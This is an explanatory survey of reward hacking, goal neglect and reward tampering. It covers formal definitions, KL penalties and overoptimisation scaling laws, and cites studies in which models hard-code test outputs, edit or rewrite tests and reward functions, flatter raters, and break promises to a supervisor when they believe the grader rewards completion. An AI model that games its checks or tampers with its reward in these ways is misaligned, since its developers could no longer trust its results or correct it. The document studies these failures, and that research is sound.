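# Reward hacking and goal neglect, and whether resource-aware objectives reduce them

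## Rewards, goals and the agents that pursue them

An artificial agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score through behaviour that its designer did not want. It neglects a goal when it fails to do part of a task that it has understood and can still report. The term "reward hacking" comes from machine learning. "Goal neglect" comes from psychology, where John Duncan and colleagues used it for people who could repeat an instruction but did not act on it. Machine learning has no standard name for the same failure in software. Researchers in several fields have suggested penalising agents for the resources they use, or for departing from their usual behaviour. Developers of language models already apply some penalties of this kind in training.

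### An agent acting in steps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by rewarding it. One example is a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a company asks it to repair a function that calculates delivery charges and to note the repair in the changelog, the file that lists changes for users. At each step the agent faces a *state*, which consists of the project's current files and everything the agent has read and done so far. It then chooses an *action*, such as opening a file or changing a line. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Each action changes the state, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits its work.

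A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent does. In the standard formulation, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapts to language models, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole task:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all the ways the task might unfold, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The sum matters because a step that earns no reward, such as reading the documentation, may make a later reward possible.

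Coding agents usually get their rewards from automated tests, which run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which examines whether agents can keep building on their own code, a verifier runs the tests after each step k. For most kinds of task, the reward r_k is 1 if the work passes every check and 0 otherwise. Most of the verifiers also re-test behaviour from earlier steps, so the agent generally cannot pass a new step by breaking old work. Where the task is to make code faster, the reward is r_k = c · v, where c is 1 only if the outputs are correct and v is 1 only if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution, so fast but incorrect code gets no reward.

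### True reward and proxy reward

The company in the example wants correct charges for every parcel, code that its engineers can read, and a changelog entry. A score that measured the agent's work against all of these would be the *true reward*. The score from the tests is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that every verifier is a proxy in this sense, partly because people often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample shows what they left out.

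A test suite can accept wrong code or reject correct code. The Qwen Team build training tasks from real code changes, and they keep a test suite only if it fails on the code before the repair and passes on the code after it. This filter shows that the tests can distinguish one wrong version from one right version, but not that they match the instruction, and the team found suites that checked something unrelated to the task or required a typo in the output. Cases of tests accepting wrong code are also well documented. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which a larger set of tests exposed incorrect programs that had passed the original tests, and another that found incorrect repairs among those accepted by SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues.

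METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the gap between proxy and true reward. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already adopted and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted its results for the reviewers' strictness. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figure may differ for agents now in use. It also doesn't measure how often models hack rewards, because many of the rejections were for untidy code, which an agent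 can write without exploiting anything.

The true reward is an idealisation. Reinforcement learning rests on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising a sum of single numbers can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports that the hypothesis holds exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. An engineer who will rank readable code against fast code only for a particular purpose has preferences that no single reward captures. "True reward" is still a useful name for what the designer wants, as long as nobody assumes it is an existing number that can be measured.

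### Training on preferences and training on checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks for which nobody can write a test, such as giving helpful advice. Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a two-point lead means about 88% for the higher-scoring answer. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The proxy reward is therefore a prediction of what paid labellers would choose,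 and the labellers stand in for the eventual users.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model attempts each problem several times, training shifts it towards the attempts that passed, and the cycle repeats over the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. One of Lambert's examples asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and checks it at n = 0, 1 and 10. A correct function earns a reward of 1, but so would a table containing only those three values. Lambert considers models fairly robust to this sort of exploitation in mathematics and code, but in the controlled experiments in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), realistic bugs in verifiers let wrong answers through, and simple optimisation methods found them. Even a verifier without bugs usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, as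 the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out; the tests for delivery charges, for example, don't cover the changelog.

### Two senses of "reward-driven"

Suppose the coding agent skips the repair and hard-codes the charges that the tests expect. People use "reward-driven" for two kinds of agent that might do this. One acts from a *reinforced habit*. The trick earned reward during training, so training made it more probable, and the agent now uses it without considering a score. The other is *reward-seeking*. It works out what the tests check and acts to pass them.

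Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should expect training to produce habits, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns routines for spotting and carrying rubbish, and nothing in that process requires it to care about the button that delivers the reward. Turner rejects the argument that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, including tidy floors, and that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that chiefly pursue it.

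Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument, conceding in a later essay on the website TurnTrout that language models learn the concept of reward from their training text before reinforcement learning starts. The models can therefore reason about reward early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen that reasoning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs that this happens. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and was given a coding task that it could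 complete only by using that tool. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A fixed habit would not explain why the late version's behavior changed so much with its belief about the grader.

The result comes from one training run of one model family, and it does not show whether the model values the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. It also does not show an agent trying to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it, which Turner still predicts will not arise spontaneously.

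An agent's written reasoning is limited evidence of its goals. Turner notes that "getting higher reward" in a model's reasoning may only mean doing well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) addresses part of this ambiguity by having a second model record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to act. But a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour.

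The distinction affects what is to blame and how to fix it. If the agent has a reinforced habit, the fault lies mainly with a test that rewarded the shortcut, and developers can fix the test and retrain the agent. Better tests help less with a reward-seeking agent, which earns full reward on them through honest work and remains ready to exploit the next flawed grader. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual cure for a wrongly learned goal, training on cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions, may fail here. An agent that correctly predicts what the grader rewards in each case is never penalised.

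### Where the intended goal can go missing

The designer can write a reward that doesn't fully capture the goal, an error called *goal misspecification*. If no test covers the changelog, an agent that learns perfectly from its reward may still never write an entry.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem as cases where the agent has the abilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. This definition excludes plain incompetence.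 The distinction matters because improving the agent's planning can make matters worse by helping it pursue the wrong goal more effectively, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a faulty reward and faulty learning can also occur together.

Finally, the agent can stop pursuing the goal partway through a task, even if the reward was right and the training sound. An agent shows goal neglect if it finishes the repair, runs the tests and submits its work without a changelog entry, although it would have said, if asked at any moment, that the task includes one. Reward hacking can also start mid-task, when an agent discovers how the tests work and exploits them. A missing changelog entry looks the same whatever the cause, so an observer has to know what the reward covered and what the agent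 could still report before naming the failure.

### Measuring a departure from default behaviour

To penalise an agent for departing from its usual behaviour, a designer must measure the departure. A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2.

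Suppose that the coding agent, on meeting a failing test, originally repairs the code 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. This is the *reference policy*, the starting point for the comparison. After further training the agent does each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

or about 0.74 bits. Other changes give quite different values:

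| New policy | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Repairs 90%, edits the test 10% | 0 nats |
| Always repairs | 0.11 nats |
| Repairs 50%, edits the test 50% | 0.51 nats |
| Always edits the test | 2.30 nats |

A policy that always takes the same action scores low on this measure if the reference policy usually takes that action, and much higher if the reference policy rarely does. The score doesn't depend on whether the action is right or wrong, so if the reference policy had edited the test 90% of the time, honest repair would score higher than editing the test.

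A *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. If a passed test is worth 1, switching entirely to editing tests can never increase the net reward at β = 1, where the penalty is 2.30, but it may well do so at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.23. The KL penalty is standard in RLHF. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, dropped it as their training runs grew longer and their rewards seemed harder to exploit. Many also began to penalise long answers, which is a way of penalising effort.

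These penalties may have opposite effects. A penalty for unusual behaviour may keep an agent close to a policy that seldom hacks, but a penalty for effort may encourage hacking and neglect, since hard-coding three memorised numbers takes fewer tokens than writing a working function, and skipping a changelog entry takes none. Could penalising an agent's use of resources make it fail less often, and if so, which resources should the penalty cover?

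## What counts as reward hacking

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes another agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the red block upside down. Few people would dispute that these agents hacked their rewards, since each gained proxy reward through behaviour that did badly on the true reward. Other cases are harder to judge because this description doesn't specify what makes a score a proxy for a goal, or how badly the behaviour must do on the true reward.

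### Three hard cases

A surprising solution isn't necessarily a reward hack. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and they know of no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Whether a surprise is welcome depends largely on what the designer wanted. For example, a researcher who uses a game only to compare learning algorithms may be glad to see an agent find a loophole.

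Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, raise two more cases. In the first, a designer trains an agent on the negative of the true reward. Higher scores then mean worse behaviour, but "hacking" seems the wrong word because the score was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. In the second, a chatbot trained on a reward model gives answers that are mediocre but not obviously bad. It falls short of the best possible true reward, but so does nearly every agent, and the term would mean little if it covered every shortfall.

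*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy reward for some action in some state is far higher than the true reward. This comparison is not enough to identify reward hacking, because the agent may never take that action and the size of the gap depends on the units of the two rewards. A proxy equal to the negative of the true reward would also meet the definition wherever the true reward is far below zero.

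### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid the problem of units by comparing how the two rewards rank policies. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected total of each reward under a policy π. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

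A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot's policy simply fixes which rooms it cleans. Switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score then never lowers the true reward.

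The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten (1 against 0.9), but lower on the true reward (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that something similar happens to almost every proxy. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and neither it nor the true reward gives all policies the same score. Then some policy is best on both rewards, and some policy is worst on both. An agent can mix these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start of the task, and changing the weight gives any expected score in between. Now suppose a third policy scores the same as a mix with a 60% chance of the best policy on the true reward, but a 70% chance on the proxy. A mix with a 65% chance beats the third policy on the true reward and loses to it on the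 proxy, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore give the same percentage as the true reward for every policy, which makes its expected totals a rescaled copy of the true ones.

The coin-toss argument needs an agent that remembers the toss, but the researchers prove the same result for agents without memory. It also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum proxy score. Apart from rescaled copies of the true reward, the only unhackable proxies give every policy the same score, which makes them useless for training. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, including the set of all policies without randomness in a finite environment. This helps little with language models, which normally sample their words and which training adjusts by small changes in probability.

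The definition is therefore too strict for sorting real cases. It counts a carefully built test suite as hackable along with the negative of the true reward, and a proxy that leads to excellent results along with one that leads to mediocre results. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats two kinds of disagreement alike. A policy with a high proxy score and a low true score is dangerous, but a complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true score usually isn't, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not also learn to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

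The theorem is more useful as a warning about prevention. Designers can rarely write a perfect copy of the true reward, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking means restricting the policies an agent can adopt or limiting how hard it optimises. They also suggest methods that don't optimise a reward.

### Comparing the result with a reference policy

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) starts from how people choose proxy rewards. A designer may write the reward with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, or learn it from data on such behaviour. The reference policy represents that behaviour. A reasonable proxy should track the true reward when the agent follows the reference policy, even if it fails elsewhere.

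To check this, run the reference policy, record both rewards for every state and action along the way, and calculate their correlation:

r = E_ref[ (R_proxy − J_proxy(ref)) / σ_proxy × (R_true − J_true(ref)) / σ_true ]

E_ref is an average over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, with later steps counting for less. R_proxy and R_true are the rewards for one state and action, and σ_proxy and σ_true are their standard deviations. J is now the average reward per step instead of the total. The score counts as a proxy if r is above 0.

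Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, after optimisation for such a proxy, has a lower true reward than the reference policy:

J_true(π) < J_true(ref).

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy. They chose this threshold because, below it, the designer might have done better to use the reference policy without optimising.

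Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the reference policy, the autonomous cars drive much as people do and higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed qualifies as a proxy. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose, but the drivers on the ramps could not move and their commutes became arbitrarily long. The true reward fell far below that of the reference policy.

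The definition gives sensible answers in all three hard cases. The negative of the true reward isn't a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward is −1. A mediocre chatbot isn't hacking if it does at least as well as its reference policy. Blocking an on-ramp is as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37, but it lowers the true reward, while Move 37 helped win the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other environments, including a simulated pandemic and a language model trained on a reward model. The language-model test is weaker evidence than the traffic test because it used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and the researchers found that an agent could hack the larger model too with enough optimisation.

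Other researchers have adopted the definition, partly because it allows proofs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and shows that a repaired reward is not hackable by proving that its best policy never does worse than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains agents against the worst proxy with a given correlation, instead of a fixed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves use the definition to derive a guarantee for penalizing departures from the reference policy.

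### What the comparison misses

Under this definition, whether an agent is hacking depends heavily on the reference policy. Suppose a coding agent's true reward is the share of tasks it repairs correctly, and the reference policy repairs 30%. After training on test results, the agent repairs 50% correctly and hard-codes the expected outputs in another 40%. Its true reward has risen, so it isn't hacking, despite the hard-coding. If the reference policy had repaired 60%, the same agent would be hacking. The definition applies to a policy's average result, but people who count hacks usually have to judge single attempts, and for those the informal description is still more useful.

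Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related criticism. The reference policy is a free choice, so doing worse than a good one need not mean doing any harm. A single threshold also provides no scale, and a policy just below it counts the same as a disastrous one. They propose two fixed points instead. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every step. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

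V ≤ V_baseline − η(V_baseline − V_orthogonal).

In the small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it. A robot that knocks over a vase scores below the baseline, but the result is far from catastrophic. This scale measures harm regardless of its cause, so it can supplement a definition of reward hacking but can't replace one.

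The definition's requirement for a proxy has two smaller gaps. Any correlation above 0 is enough, so a score that barely tracks the goal qualifies. The correlation is also undefined if the reference policy never passes a test, because the proxy reward then never varies. This could easily happen on very hard tasks.

Taken literally, the definition also counts incompetent agents as reward hackers, such as one whose training went wrong and left it worse than the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward. Marklund and colleagues restate the definition to exclude these cases by requiring that the policy do better than the reference policy on the proxy and worse on the true reward.

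### Tampering with the reward

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit flawed rewards, as in the Lego task, from hacks that exploit environments with too few constraints. In an example of the second kind, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A designer would fix the Lego task by changing the reward and the walking task by changing the simulator, but the boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

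*Reward tampering* is a narrower idea. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for an agent that interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the reward function, change the feedback used to train that function, or corrupt the information the function receives. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The CoastRunners agent did not tamper with its reward, because it collected its points under the game's normal scoring. A coding agent that rewrites the tests that determine its reward is tampering, but one that hard-codes the expected delivery charges is not, because it exploits the tests without changing them.

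Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. They consider the line between the two imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. The distinction still matters for prevention, because more thorough tests stop an agent from hard-coding three answers but not from overwriting the tests. The two behaviours also need separate evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1% of cases and after an artificial course of training. The review warns against equating this with ordinary exploitation of a badly specified task.

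### Honest mistakes

An agent that misunderstands its task can also score badly on the true reward, or score well by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden one that measured safety. In one world, the hidden reward depended on the agent not resisting shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

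Another of their worlds was a boat race in which the agent was supposed to complete laps. The prompts didn't mention this goal, so the researchers tested whether ambiguity explained the poor results. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking model achieved without being told. They conclude that ambiguity isn't the main problem, but the 31-point gain suggests that it was a large part of this model's problem. The model's visible score before the hint was about −20, so it had hardly been exploiting the visible reward.

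GPT-5-mini's behavior looks more like reward hacking. It stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, and continued after its reasoning described the loop. But the Thinking model, which ran laps as intended, earned more of both rewards, with 24 against 9 on the visible one. GPT-5-mini's strategy was therefore poor by either measure, and a loop like this can come from bad planning as well as from a bad reward.

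### Flattery and influence over raters

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, may or may not be reward hacking. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that a person may approve of a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. If approval is the training reward, training makes such summaries more common, and the model gains proxy reward at the expense of true reward. A model could also learn flattery by imitating text, without being rewarded for it, so you can't tell the cause from a flattering answer alone. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even rewarded flattery isn't reward hacking if the model is still more useful overall than its reference policy.

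Ward and colleagues are more concerned about systems that change the people who judge them. A recommender system can maximise engagement by influencing its users' moods and preferences. This comes close to tampering, because the users' reactions are part of the process that produces the reward.

### Loose usage

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. The paper by Skalse and colleagues has two titles, and appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term now covers two things. One is *misspecified-reward exploitation*, in which training reinforces behaviour that the developers didn't want to reward. The other is *task gaming*, in which a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. They often occur together, as when training rewards a model for hard-coding test answers. But training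 can reward sycophancy without any cheating at a task, and a model can learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking without being rewarded for it.

The distinction matters most when researchers test a finished model. METR calls any cheating on its evaluations "reward hacking", but it acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, that the model receives no reward for its scores on them. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training. The essay's author replies that other explanations are possible, such as a habit of persistence that sound training had encouraged. The author also notes that the two meanings nearly coincide for a reward-seeking model, which treats getting a high reward as its task, but says that nobody has yet observed such a model. Experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues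 now cast doubt on that claim.

Some writers extend the term beyond reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies it to a system that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays. The system partly relied on recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This could happen even if every label were correct, so it is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking.

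*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also counts putting too little effort into unmeasured aspects of quality as reward hacking. By this definition, an agent that omits an untested changelog entry is hacking its reward, even though it has exploited nothing. The survey recommends that studies report how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. If the agent still omits the entry after being retrained with a test for it, a gap in the reward is no longer enough to explain the omission.

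## Why optimising a proxy reward produces hacking

The usual argument that optimising a proxy reward leads to reward hacking has four premises:

1. The proxy leaves out something that the designer wants.
2. Beyond some point, more of what the proxy measures means less of what it leaves out.
3. The agent can reach states where the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low.
4. Training, or the agent's own search, tends to find those states.

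If all four premises hold, enough optimisation pressure will make the agent do badly on the true reward. But any of them can fail, so a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to hacking.

### Objections to the premises

Some proxies leave out nothing important. Wang and Huang (2026) concede in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that formal verification could in principle cover every aspect of quality. A proxy can also be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

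Most agents do work that nobody can check completely, and correcting one flaw in a reward can introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, because reward models tend to favour long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

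The objection to the second premise is that measured and unmeasured qualities often improve together. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the proxies but not for the other four. In the Atari game Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points, although some found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

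A positive correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward does not guarantee safety, because it may not hold once the agent behaves differently. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations in most of the cases where hacking occurred.

The third premise fails if the agent is very unlikely to find the exploit by chance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, for a simplified model of training, that wrong rewards hardly matter if they apply only to outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. If a coding agent edits tests once in a billion attempts, training may never reinforce the habit. But the result holds only if the starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it gives little assurance for long runs. An agent that can read its tests and reason about them may also be quite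 likely to think of an exploit from the start.

As for the fourth premise, training doesn't search every possible policy for the highest score. The usual methods make an output more probable if it scores above the current average, and they do so faster if it is already common. Shang and colleagues prove that training can therefore get stuck on common but mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. This can delay both the discovery of an exploit and real improvement. Some reward errors therefore help, because a proxy that undervalues mediocre outputs can steer training away from them and raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward would.

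### Selecting for error

When scores are imperfect, choosing the highest-scoring of many options favours those whose scores are too high. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 candidate fixes and submits the one that a reward model scores highest. The candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

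The winning score will average about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. The winner is a good repair, but only half as good as its score suggests, and the best candidate has an average true value of 3.2. If the errors are twice as large, the winning score averages 7.2, of which only 1.4 is true value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true value X and the error Z are independent, follow bell curves and have mean 0, an option with score s has an expected true value of

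s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The expected true value always rises with the score, so errors of this kind make the winner disappointing but never make further search harmful. For the true reward to fall, some of the highest scores must belong to bad options. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 hard-codes the expected outputs, and that each such candidate has a score of 10 and a true value of −3. The average true value of the winner is then:

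| Number of candidates | Random errors only | With hard-coded candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

More candidates help at first because a small search rarely finds a hard-coded one. Once the search is large, it almost always finds one, and the reward model then picks it.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

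Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

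They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R, counted from its starting level, followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they erode. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

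Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment does not capture any gap between people's ratings and what they want.

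In four of the five cases where Pan and colleagues saw the true reward drop, it dropped suddenly as the agents' neural networks grew. In a traffic task like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway, while only larger ones held them on the on-ramp. A developer who extrapolated from the small networks would have had no warning of the drop. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger language model reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes.

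*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that regularly retraining the reward model on new feedback helps, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues had similarly predicted that k rounds of retraining would add βd log k to the final reward, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two.

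The curve can also take other shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods such as best-of-n sampling and finds that, depending on the proxy, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what may be a fall from the start in a model trained on legal reasoning. Over three early checkpoints, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. If accuracy rose at first, it did so before the first checkpoint. In a test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

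Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(K, log M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a fall. Data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful K, from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, but raises the gain by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold reward model fitted this prediction well, although with the smallest proxies log M fitted about as well as its square root.

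One step in their proof helps to explain the fall. An ideal proxy would equal the expected true reward given the data. Optimising it harder would never lower the expected true reward, because the two are equal on average. Real reward models do worse because they can overrate unfamiliar answers.

### Moving effort to what the reward measures

Economists have studied a similar problem in how people are paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and good writing. Their model supports this concern. When a worker divides attention among several tasks, paying more for one draws attention away from the others. If an important task is hard to measure, a fixed wage may work best.

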